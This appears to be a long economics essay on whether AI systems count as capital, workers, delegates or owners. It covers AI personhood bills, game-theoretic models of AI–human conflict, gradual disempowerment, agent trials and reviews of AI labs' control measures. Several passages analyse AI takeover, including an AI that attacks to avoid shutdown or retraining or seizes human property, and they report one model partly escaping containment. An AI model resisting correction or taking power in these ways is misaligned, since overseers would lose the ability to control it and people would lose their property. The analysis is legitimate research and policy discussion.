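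Tennessee's legislature passed a similar bill in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists it as the fourth state law, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still described it as pending in late June. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for its own bill in March. Cody Maynard, the representative who filed it, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri were also pending in June.

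The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* comes closest to writing the capital convention into law. It would bar AI systems from owning or controlling any property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and would assign everything an AI system generates to the person responsible for the system. It would also void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company.

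Bans like this determine who holds the title but have much less effect on who makes the decisions. A human director who approved every recommendation from an AI adviser without reading it would apparently comply with the Ohio bill. The sponsors mostly want to keep people accountable for harm, protect children or uphold religious beliefs. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* mentions a more economic reason, that personhood could let AI systems legally accumulate resources and power. It takes no firm position on this and advises lawmakers to leave the question open.

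### Companies owned by people and run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form that falls short of AI ownership. It starts from the practical problem of identifying which AI did something. Suppose someone lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and uses models from other companies, which in turn use an outside mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the new setup has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one made the decision.

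Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI would run it, but people would have to own it and disclose their ownership. The owners would give an AI manager a secure digital key, and the manager could issue more limited keys to other programs, such as one that allowed purchases of up to $100. Anything a program did with a valid key would count as the company's act, so a victim would know whom to sue. The owners could lose what they had invested but usually nothing more.

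An A-corp splits ownership between AI, which decides how to use the assets, and people, who are entitled to the income left over. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to guard the company's assets carefully, because almost any goal requires money and computing power. Companies that gave keys to the wrong programs would lose their assets and fail. The survivors would pursue coherent goals, so fines would deter them.

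But those goals would mostly be the managers' goals, and a company that is deterred from breaking the law might still not serve its owners. Suppose two A-corps each earn 10 percent a year, and one pays half its earnings to its owners while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the second is about ten times as large as the first. Competition could therefore favor managers who pay their owners little, unless owners insist on dividends and can replace a manager who refuses.

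Parts of the A-corp may already be legal. Delaware requires corporate directors to be human, but Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that software can already control other kinds of business entity. Ohio's bill would rule out the A-corp because an AI could not be its manager.

### Could rights for AI prevent a conflict?

Salib and Goldstein propose making people safer by letting AI systems own property. They consider systems that plan strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and have some chance, but no certainty, of escaping human control. A company that owns such a system has a strong reason to replace it, because a system whose goals overlap 80 percent with its owner's is worth much more than one with 40 percent overlap. The system then has a reason to resist. The company benefits from shutting it down, but everyone else shares the risk that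 it retaliates.

Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts. The payoffs are as follows:

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the other side leaves you alone, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If it attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. So both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each would have 3,000 if neither attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein made up the numbers, and only their order matters for this result.

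Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to delete it. A law against deleting it might help, but only under narrow conditions. People would still make the AI work for them, and it would obey only if obeying were worth more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. People would need more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. A one-sided attack would therefore have to be worth more than 4,000 to satisfy both. If it is worth 5,000, the AI could get 1,500 and people 3,500, for example, but 3,999 would be too little. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

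The two sides could not simply sign a peace treaty either, because if one broke it by destroying the other, nobody would be left to go to court. Ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, are small enough for courts to enforce. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned slightly more than a successful surprise attack would bring, and they can go on trading. Salib and Goldstein conclude that AI needs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They leave open whether AI should vote, and think that giving it rights to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction would make people less safe.

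### How far the argument goes

The figure of 1,667 trades ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but even an unlimited number may not be enough. If each trade is worth 5 percent less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60, far less than the prize of 5,000. The argument works if trades are frequent enough. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, trade must bring in more than 250 a year to beat the prize, which takes 84 trades a year.

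Salib and Goldstein's appendix has a three-round version in which each trade is worth 4 to each side and an attacker's total payoff is 10 no matter when it attacks. Three trades give each side 12, so peace appears better than attacking, even in the last round. But a real attacker would keep the 8 it had earned from the first two trades and take the 10 as well. Peace therefore depends on neither side being able to foresee a last round. Salib and Goldstein do say elsewhere that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

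Mistrust can lead to war even if trade is worth more than a successful attack, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If trade is worth 6,000, keeping the peace is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a likelihood of about 17 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this problem and suggest granting the rights while AI is still weak, because giving up some of AI's output before they have to would show that people are sincere.

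People must also have something to sell. An AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers, if doing the work itself would tie up chips that it could put to better use. But if energy were the scarce input, employing people could become the worse option, because they need energy to live. The AI would then have a strong incentive, in Salib and Goldstein's words, to "let humans starve in the dark". They also accept that the argument fails for an AI powerful enough to defeat people while losing almost nothing.

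Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who traded Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. These findings are encouraging, but they come from groups with broadly similar abilities, so they are weak evidence about a case in which one side can do nearly everything the other can.

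Salib and Goldstein also claim that giving AI systems rights would make the world richer, because each contract moves goods or work to where they are worth more. But the companies that own AI systems can already sell the systems' work and buy whatever they need. Rights would raise output only if some of the systems' capacity is being wasted. For example, an owner might delete a capable system because its goals are awkward, or a system might hold back effort because it gains nothing from working. A system that holds back might do more if it were paid, but it would spend its pay on its own goals, so people could end up with less even if output rose.

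### When taking pays better than trading

Growth models leave out theft and the cost of preventing it, which amounts to assuming that nobody can gain by taking. Suppose an AI gains 5 a year by trading with people and has a discount factor of 0.95. Trade is then worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. If the AI could instead try to seize property worth 300, at a cost of 20, the attempt would be worth

p · 300 − 20

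where p is the chance of success. If p is 50 percent, the attempt is worth 130, so taking beats trading. If p is 30 percent, it is worth only 70. The two are equal at 40 percent. A model with free enforcement has no p in it, and so can't show how much people's income depends on courts, police and armies keeping p low.

People could also protect themselves by making their property less useful to a thief. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AI more than people. If people could destroy a third of the prize, an attempt to seize it with even odds of success would be worth 80 to the AI, and it would gain more by trading.

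Patience doesn't necessarily make peace more likely. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the prize stays at 5,000 however patient the players are, while the gains from trade keep adding up. But someone who seizes productive capital also gets income from it every year. Suppose the 300 is the value of capital that earns 15 a year, and the discount factor rises to 0.99. Trade is then worth 500 and the capital 1,500, so an attempt to seize the capital with even odds of success is worth 730.

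Automation also makes seizing property more attractive. In the earlier example with a labor share of 5 percent, an AI that seized people's half of the capital would gain 47.5 a year out of an output of 100. It would lose only its gains from trading with people, which may be very small if machines can do almost all the work. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has warned economists against assuming that a powerful AI would trade for things it could seize.

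Economists who study conflict don't assume that property is secure. In models by Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas, each side divides its resources between production and arms, and the arms determine how the two sides divide what they produce. In a simple version, a side's share of total output equals its share of total arms:

share = F₁/(F₁ + F₂)

where F₁ is what it spends on arms and F₂ is what the other side spends. If each side has 100, each spends 50 on arms in equilibrium. They produce 100 between them instead of 200, and each gets 50. Nobody has attacked anybody, but half the resources have gone into preventing or preparing for an attack.

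If one side has 100 units of resources and the other has 200, each spends 75 on arms and they split the remaining 150 equally. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side does relatively well because it gains more by fighting over the large total than by adding a little to it. This result could reassure people in an economy where AI owns most of the capital only if fighting is not too decisive. If a small advantage in arms nearly guaranteed victory, the richer side could outspend the poorer and take almost everything. The example also assumes that both sides get equally effective arms for the same spending.

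Skaperdas showed that two sides can remain unarmed without any law if arms are ineffective enough. He also found that the less productive side may have more power, because it gives up less by arming. People whose labor had lost its value would be the less productive side, which fits Trammell and Patel's suggestion that people might keep some leverage through their ability to destroy things. An AI that was much better at both fighting and producing would remove this advantage.

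A threat of war can transfer property without a fight. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war between AI and people would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would win half the time. War is then worth 40 percent of the total to each side, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If we change the example so that AI would win 90 percent of the time, war is worth 72 percent to AI and 8 percent to people, and a peaceful division could leave people with anything from 8 to 28 percent. The destruction war would cause still gives both sides a reason to prefer peace, but it no longer protects most of what people own.

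People who expected this might attack while the odds were even, because 40 percent now is better than 28 percent later. Salib and Goldstein argue that growth from trade would remove this temptation. For that to happen in the example, total resources would have to grow by more than 43 percent if people expected to keep 28 percent of them, and more than fivefold if they expected to keep 8 percent.

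### Losing control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a seizure of power. Its argument includes Kulveit's point that people control the state partly because they staff it, and also covers the economy and culture. Firms serve people partly because they need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, businesses and governments have less reason to respond to what people want. Losing influence in the economy also makes it harder for people to defend their influence in politics, and vice versa. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes the political end point as a state that is effective but gives people no democratic way to take part.

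This could happen even while people own everything. Suppose the trustees of one pension fund sometimes overrule its AI investment adviser and earn 5 percent a year, while the trustees of another never do and earn 6 percent. After 30 years, a saver in the second fund has a third more money. Each saver is better off choosing the second fund, but if they all do, people no longer make the investment decisions. This can happen even if the AI advisers have no goals of their own.

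*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models a version of this in government. Officials busy with visible crises leave more and more decisions to fast AI systems, and so lose the expertise they would need to challenge them. Elections continue, but elected representatives merely approve what the systems recommend. In the simulation, people lose the ability to recover control within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These estimates depend on how strongly the model assumes that each loss of human ability leads to the next, so they are not much use as forecasts.

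Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, and they organize, strike and vote. They also act on what they expect, as when a rumor that a bank will fail causes a run that makes it fail. Jedlička therefore thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval, a "social singularity", before the technology has the effects people fear.

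The state laws on AI personhood support Jedlička's view, since legislators acted before AI systems were asking to own anything. But a ban on AI ownership wouldn't affect the pension funds, where people gain individually by giving up control. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or unopposed, but it doesn't show that the opposition would succeed. Conflict over AI could also leave a society worse off than if it had declined without resistance.

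### Would human ownership of capital last?

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), an essay by L Rudolf L, argues that owners of capital would become more powerful. Today money is a poor way to buy talent, because talent is hard to recognize and many talented people care about things besides money. With AI that can do any job, anyone with enough money could run as many copies of an expert AI as they liked. Workers would also lose the power that comes from being needed. It would therefore be easier for rich people to keep their position and harder for people without capital to catch up.

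In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge argues that owning capital would not keep people in charge. Millidge compares people to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution to show how new kinds of capital can displace old owners. Aristocrats owned the most important asset of their time and had great political power, but industrialists eventually overtook them.

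Property rights can protect what people own without protecting their share of income. Suppose landowners receive half of all income, and their rents stay constant while other income grows by 3 percent a year. After a century, they still own all the land and are no poorer, but their share of income has fallen to about 5 percent.

A modern investor can buy an index fund and own part of every company in the index, without having to guess which kind of capital will matter next. Landowners could also have sold land and bought railway shares, and some did. An index fund works as long as new companies sell shares to the public and the people or AI systems running them pass the profits on. If the most valuable companies remain private, as Trammell and Patel expect, ordinary investors will miss much of the growth.

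Banning AIs from owning property would answer part of Millidge's argument, because every new company would then have to belong to a person or to an institution such as a foundation. People as a group could then lose ownership of the capital only to institutions that no person owned. But a handful of people might own most of it, and even they might not control it. L Rudolf L's argument is convincing if AI reliably does what its owner asks, because money then buys results directly. Millidge's is stronger if owners can't judge whether their AI is serving them, or would lose too much by overruling it.

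### Why weak owners are safe today

Many people own things they couldn't defend by themselves. Retirees do no paid work, yet nobody confiscates their savings on the grounds that the economy no longer needs their labor. Children inherit houses. Salib and Goldstein give the example of immigrants and foreign companies, who can't vote in most American elections but can enforce contracts in American courts. Few governments tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless. If institutions protect all these owners, they might also protect people who own shares in an economy run by AI.

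Some of the reasons the property of retirees and foreign companies is protected today wouldn't carry over to an economy run by AI. Retirees are safe partly because they vote, have children who care about them, and are supported by workers who mostly expect to retire themselves, whereas AI systems don't expect to become human. Governments treat foreign companies well partly to attract their business, a reason that lasts only while the companies have something to offer.

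A more promising reason is that owners care about precedent. A government that seizes one group's savings makes other savers nervous. AI systems that traded with each other would probably want dependable property rules, and they might find it simpler and safer to keep the existing rules, which also let people own property, than to make exceptions.

But societies have made such exceptions and kept the rules for everyone else. Slaveholders in the American South could rely on courts to enforce their contracts while the law treated other people as their property. Salib and Goldstein also quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practicing Judaism and used the money to find more victims. Lenders could not collect debts from an arrested merchant, so foreigners grew reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.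 The damage to trade was obvious, but the king and the nobility could do little to stop the seizures.

Foreign lenders in Portugal couldn't easily tell which merchants the Inquisition would accuse, so its seizures made lending to all of them risky. It would be much easier to tell people from AI systems. AI owners could therefore take property from people with less reason to worry that they would be next.

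## Which description fits the AI systems of 2026?

No AI system can legally own property in 2026, but today's systems could still be tools, substitute workers or delegates. Autonomy alone doesn't show which description fits, so legal ownership, practical control and independent goals each need separate evidence.

Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, sorts AI systems by how much people leave to them.

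| Stage | Who does what | Korinek's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | AI computes, a person decides | Spreadsheets, optimization |
| Adviser | AI recommends, a person approves | Credit scoring, search ranking |
| Delegated agent | A person sets the objective, AI decides | Algorithmic trading, ad pricing |
| Autonomous actor | AI interprets or sets the objective | Frontier AI systems, perhaps AGI |

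Korinek thinks AI is moving rapidly from adviser to delegated agent, and that economists have barely begun to think about anything past the adviser stage. The sequence covers decisions but not income or property. A bank's trading algorithm that picks its own trades is a delegated agent in this table, but if it reliably maximizes the bank's profit, an economist can still model it as a substitute worker.

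The final stage combines two different abilities, interpreting an objective and setting one. An assistant asked to book a cheap flight has to interpret the request, because the traveler didn't say whether two layovers would be acceptable. Setting the objective would mean deciding whether to travel at all. AI products constantly interpret objectives, but that doesn't make them independent.

### What companies buy and own

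The evidence for calling AI capital is strongest on ownership. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, describe AI as a composite of software, data and computing power. All three already have a place in the national accounts, although no line in the accounts separates AI from the rest. They estimate worldwide revenue in 2025 for each layer of the industry:

| Layer | Revenue in 2025 |
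|---|---|
| Applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants | $19 billion |
| Access to AI models, sold to developers | $20 billion |
| Tools for building AI products | $6.4 billion |
| Cloud computing for AI | $27 billion |
| AI chips | $180 billion |

The figures are rough, but all of this money goes to companies. Chipmakers took in about two and a half times as much as the other four layers combined.

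AI also loses value as equipment does. AI companies charge developers by the token, a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the price of a million tokens from a leading model fell from $45 to $21. The newer models were also more capable, and Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of a constant level of capability fell by 38.5 percent a year, to about $8. That estimate is shaky because it relies on only 19 model releases and divides prices by a capability score that has no natural zero. The scores they describe rose by roughly a third over the period, which would put the adjusted price nearer $16. Under either estimate, newer models quickly undercut the ones a company already owns.

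Most businesses that use AI pay for it as they go instead of buying it, which makes AI hard to see in the statistics. Suppose a delivery firm pays $600,000 in wages, earns $20,000 from AI software it owns and spends $80,000 on AI through the cloud. Statisticians count the $80,000 as a running cost, like fuel, so the firm's income from AI looks like 3 percent of its wage bill. If they counted the payment as rent on capital, the figure would be 17 percent. The missing income is counted in the cloud provider's profits, so the national total hardly changes. The 2025 accounting standard treats some long-term contracts as the customer's assets, but not ordinary pay-per-use.

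Renting also separates the owner of an AI system from whoever directs it. A cloud company owns the chips, a developer owns the model, and the delivery firm decides what to ask for. People run all three companies, so the capital convention still holds, but "the owner's goals" no longer refers to a single party.

The accounts contain much less information about control. A statistician would record the same software subscription whether the software wrote the firm's invoices or decided which employees worked on Sunday. Bontadini and colleagues point out that a production function assumes the firm has already solved how to coordinate its people and equipment. They regard coordination as a task in its own right, and AI is starting to do parts of it, such as monitoring supply chains.

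### The case for a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for the tool description in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products and from adoption, which can take far longer. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

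Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do (capability) from what its operators let it affect (power). Firms can monitor a system, restrict its access, require approval for important steps and keep a way to shut it off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision, partly because poorly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes to be worth using.

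Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't require AI to be weak, so the rapid progress since they wrote doesn't refute it. The evidence on adoption is mixed. Bontadini and colleagues find a pattern consistent with firms having invested too little in reorganizing themselves to get the full benefit of AI, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But consumers have taken up some AI products within weeks. Their claim about power is more vulnerable. Operators choose how much access to grant AI, and a firm whose rivals grant more may feel it has to follow. Expensive mistakes would discourage this, but errors as small as those in Ely and Szentes's model would not.

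Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, is more dismissive of AI autonomy. In *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*), Mueller argues that people who fear AGI attribute human motives, such as self-preservation, to machines that humans build, and assume that superior intelligence would bring unlimited physical power. This is a reasonable objection to describing current AI as a future owner. It works less well against the delegate description, because a system can work against its owner without having motives, as the boat-racing program did when it circled for points.

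### Assistants that spend their users' money

In 2025, Horton and colleagues described AI agents that would search, negotiate and buy things for people, and noted that such products didn't yet exist in the form they imagined. By late 2026, Meta and OpenAI both offered products close to that description.

Meta's agent, Muse, can browse the web, send emails and book travel. In *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse agents in the first six weeks, and that a quarter of adopters use theirs daily. The most common use is shopping, with an average purchase of over $200. Meta had to ask its payment company to raise credit limits because people were buying more than expected.

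OpenAI's agents, called Dots, handle ongoing tasks, such as watching for an increase in the user's internet bill and looking for a better deal. They can sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz 2026, *Dots opens up*) and will soon have their own email addresses (Keverenge 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). But users must approve some important steps. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need approval. In Korinek's sequence, the Dot is a delegated agent while it watches prices and an adviser when it needs approval for a refund or purchase.

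An assistant like this can fail its user even if it has no goals of its own, because users can't describe every preference. Horton and colleagues expect this to matter more for some tasks than for others. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes, while a buyer may care about schools, noise, commuting time and dozens of other things. The same assistant could therefore serve the seller well and the buyer poorly. An assistant also needs to recognize when to stop and ask the user.

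A more familiar conflict comes from the company behind the assistant. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. In an invented example, one shop sells a pair of headphones for $100 and pays no fee, while another sells the same pair for $104 and pays Meta 5 percent. The user saves $4 by buying from the first shop, but Meta then misses out on a $5.20 fee. If Muse favored the second shop, it would be a good delegate for Meta but a bad one for the user. There is no evidence that Meta steers purchases this way. Human brokers who earn commissions create the same problem, and economists can model it without assuming that the AI has goals of its own.

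### AI in charge of a shop

A few trials have gone further and let AI run a business. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to *Project Vend* (2025), the model chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the physical work.

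The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. It also offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. On an item that costs $8 and sells for $10, that discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss.

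In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, though customers could still talk them into bad decisions. *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, which put it more than $1,000 in the red.

Models have improved a great deal since then, so these losses are a poor guide to how well AI could run a shop today. The mistakes probably arose because, as Anthropic suggested, training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree with customers. The owner wanted a profit, but the model tried to please whoever was talking to it. This is a mild case of a delegate with the wrong goal, and the goal came from deliberate training for a different job. The model never came close to being an owner, since the budget and any profit belonged to someone else.

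### Do AI systems have stable goals?

Economists expect an agent's preferences to be consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested language models for this consistency by repeatedly asking them to choose between two outcomes. The researchers then looked for a set of scores, one for each outcome, that would predict the choices. The scores predicted larger models' choices better, and those models contradicted themselves less often. The models also had some preferences that no developer would have chosen on purpose, such as valuing lives in some countries more than lives in others.

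Ariba Khan and colleagues (2025) reached a more skeptical conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation*, which studies whether surveys can measure the cultural values of language models. The models' answers often changed with the format of the question. The researchers also revisited the comparison of lives and let the model treat the two sides as equal. It often did, and the apparent ranking became much weaker.

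Forcing a model to choose can make a slight preference look like a strong one. A model might rate two outcomes as equal 95 times out of 100 and favor the first in the other five. If it has to choose and breaks every tie in favor of the first, it will pick the first all 100 times and look completely certain.

Both sets of results can be right, since a model's choices could be consistent within one format but change when the format does. The studies also asked hypothetical questions, and the answers may not predict what a system does when it controls a bank account.

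Even perfectly stable preferences wouldn't show that a system has goals of its own, since a program that always preferred whatever made its owner richer would pass every test of consistency. Unstable preferences are a problem too, because a seller can easily manipulate an assistant whose priorities depend on how someone phrases a question.

### Trade among AI agents

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied behavior instead of stated preferences. They tested whether AI agents would trade and organize themselves without being told to. They set up 24 small worlds, each with six identical agents running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model, and ran each world for up to 25 days.

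Every agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a small amount for each use of the model, and was removed from the world when it reached zero. Solving a cybersecurity puzzle earned 14, 22 or 34 units, but only three puzzles were available each day. The agents could send messages, hold elections and give each other energy.

In the main comparison, which covered 12 worlds, half the elected leaders decided who got the puzzles. The other half had only a title, and the computer handed out puzzles at random. The agents made 86 transfers of energy across these worlds. Of the 34 that went to agents who had too little energy for the next day's charge, 32 were large enough to cover it. Agents also made loans and traded votes for access to puzzles. One promised a puzzle to another agent in return for support, won the election, gave the puzzles to three others and later admitted breaking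 the promise.

Zhang and Shang's measure of inequality, which averages the Gini coefficients for energy and for access to puzzles, was 0.085 higher where leaders had real power. Those leaders also gave themselves more of the work, but there were fewer days when nobody got any.

The agents in these economies transferred little energy to each other. The 86 transfers totaled about 135 units, or 4 percent of all the energy the agents started with or earned. The average gift or loan covered about half a day's upkeep.

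Zhang and Shang also removed the instruction to survive, which made little difference to how often agents rescued one another. When running out of energy had no consequences, the agents made only 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds, but they kept competing for puzzles. So the agents responded to the rules and not just to the wording of the prompt.

The evidence that trade depends on having productive work is much weaker. It comes from one additional world with no puzzles, where nobody transferred anything. But the agents there dropped out with energy left because they had reached a limit on using the model, so a gift of energy would not have saved any of them.

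The experiment shows that current AI systems can behave like economic agents when someone gives them a budget, scarce work and a way to trade. It can't show that they would seek resources without that setup, because the experimenters created the scarcity, the elections and the payment system, and the models had learned from human-written text, in which people lend, campaign and break promises.

### Who can stop them?

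Practical control matters most for the strongest models, and much of the evidence comes from the companies that build them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment in the company's models is very unlikely. It lists as limitations that the models may have stronger covert abilities, or recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They were much less confident in Anthropic's safeguards and in its evidence about the models' goals. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

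A developer can hope to keep safety that rests on good training as its models improve, but progress will erode safety that rests on the models' limits. A separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Ely and Szentes's inherited errors are also most plausible when AI helps design its successors.

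OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models in the autumn, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how OpenAI now contains models during research and monitors them closely once its own staff start using them. The episode is mixed evidence, because containment partly failed but the company could still stop the training, and did so at its own expense.

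### The four roles in 2026

Different systems fit different roles, and some fit more than one.

| System | Who owns it | Who controls it in practice | Signs of a conflicting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rented through the cloud | The developer and the cloud company | The customer, within the provider's rules | Mostly ordinary errors |
| Dots and Muse | OpenAI and Meta | The user and the company | Possible pull toward the company's revenue |
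| The shopkeeper in *Project Vend* | Anthropic | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Too eager to please customers |
| The strongest models inside AI companies | The developer | The developer, with some lapses | Tests can't rule one out |

The tool description fits a chatbot that drafts a letter for someone to check, and it still describes the ownership of AI well in general. It is an increasingly poor description of who makes the decisions, since a Dot can work on an assignment while its user is asleep.

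"Substitute worker" is the best default description of AI agents that carry out long tasks. It accounts for their independence without attributing goals to them, and it assigns the income from their work to whoever receives it. Economists studying wages or productivity can probably use it with little loss of accuracy.

Some AI systems are already delegates in the economic sense, because what they do can differ from what their principals want in ways that cost money. The gaps documented so far have mostly come from vague instructions, training for a different purpose or, potentially, a company's interest in the sale, none of which requires an AI with a stable agenda of its own. METR considers it likely that the strongest models have no such agenda, but says this judgment is not yet well supported.

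No current system is an owner. Muse can spend $200 of its user's money, but it can't keep the change.

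## Does the convention lead economists to discount catastrophe?

Calling AI capital is reasonable for accounting purposes as long as no AI system owns anything. Some critics argue that it is also dangerous, because capital has no motives and can't fight, so economists who think of AI as capital don't ask what a very capable AI would want or whether people could stop it. Whether AI systems would take power from people depends on the answers to those questions.

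The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes claimed in a 2025 essay that an education in economics makes people worse at thinking about future AI.

### Byrnes's case against the textbook

Byrnes is describing AI that doesn't exist yet, a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that could do what ambitious adults do, such as running a company for years or learning an unfamiliar job. Economists have different expectations of labor and capital, and Byrnes thinks this AI would not fit either set because it would be a manufactured product that acts much more like labor.

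Byrnes also argues that the market for such AI could never settle at an equilibrium price. When a population grows, wages needn't fall in the long run, because the amount of work isn't fixed. When an industry makes more of a product, the price usually falls, because manufacturers learn from experience. AGI would have both properties. Suppose an AI worker costs $5 an hour to run and earns $20. Firms build more of them, the new ones still earn about $20, and experience lowers the running cost to $4, so firms build even more. Byrnes expects growth far beyond anything in economic history. Humanity has already grown in a similar way, from a few thousand people to 8 billion with an $80 trillion economy.

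Another complaint is that economists treat GDP growth as a measure of how much the world is changing. If a new technology is cheap and regulation keeps the rest of the economy expensive, GDP may grow slowly while daily life changes radically. So a forecast of modest GDP growth doesn't show that AI will have modest effects.

Byrnes's most important complaint is that economics courses teach too little about force. Introductory courses cover the proof that trade is better for everyone than isolation, but spend much less time on "killing people and taking their stuff", which sometimes benefits the aggressor more than either. Byrnes thinks of AGI as a new intelligent species that would eventually be smarter and more numerous than people. Anyone who has read about colonialism or seen films about robots will ask what the newcomers want, who has the weapons, and whether the newcomers would stay friendly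 once they grew stronger. Byrnes says economics students learn to think of AI as something like an injection-molding machine and stop asking these questions.

Jakub Growiec, the economist who divides inputs into hardware and software, agreed in a comment, writing that fellow economists typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool in people's hands.

### Misreading a word or doubting the technology?

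Another commenter thought Byrnes had the wrong explanation, and argued that economists leave out AI coups and AI entrepreneurs because they don't expect AI to have the necessary abilities or inclinations, not because they confuse it with a machine tool. The commenter quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who considers AI partly an increase in labor, partly in capital and partly in productivity, and so hasn't been misled by the word "capital".

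Byrnes replied that there is nothing wrong with saying that AGI would transform the world but probably won't arrive soon. Byrnes was criticizing economists who can't take the possibility seriously at all. They know that economies don't double in a few months, so they conclude that a technology that would make them do so can't exist. Byrnes thinks the inference should run the other way. Byrnes also rejected the idea that the dispute is only about the next decade, arguing that people plan for the climate of 2100, and that anyone who really expected AI far beyond human ability within 50 years would let that shape their whole outlook.

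The argument about equilibrium is weaker. A market can clear every day while the quantity sold keeps growing, as happens in many economic models. In the AK model, a machine rents for the same price every year while the number of machines grows by 10 percent. Byrnes is right that the economy might have no resting point, but economists can model it without one. Shortages of chips or electricity could also push costs up. Byrnes expects designers to find ways around them, since human brains are thinking machines made from common ingredients, such as sugar and water.

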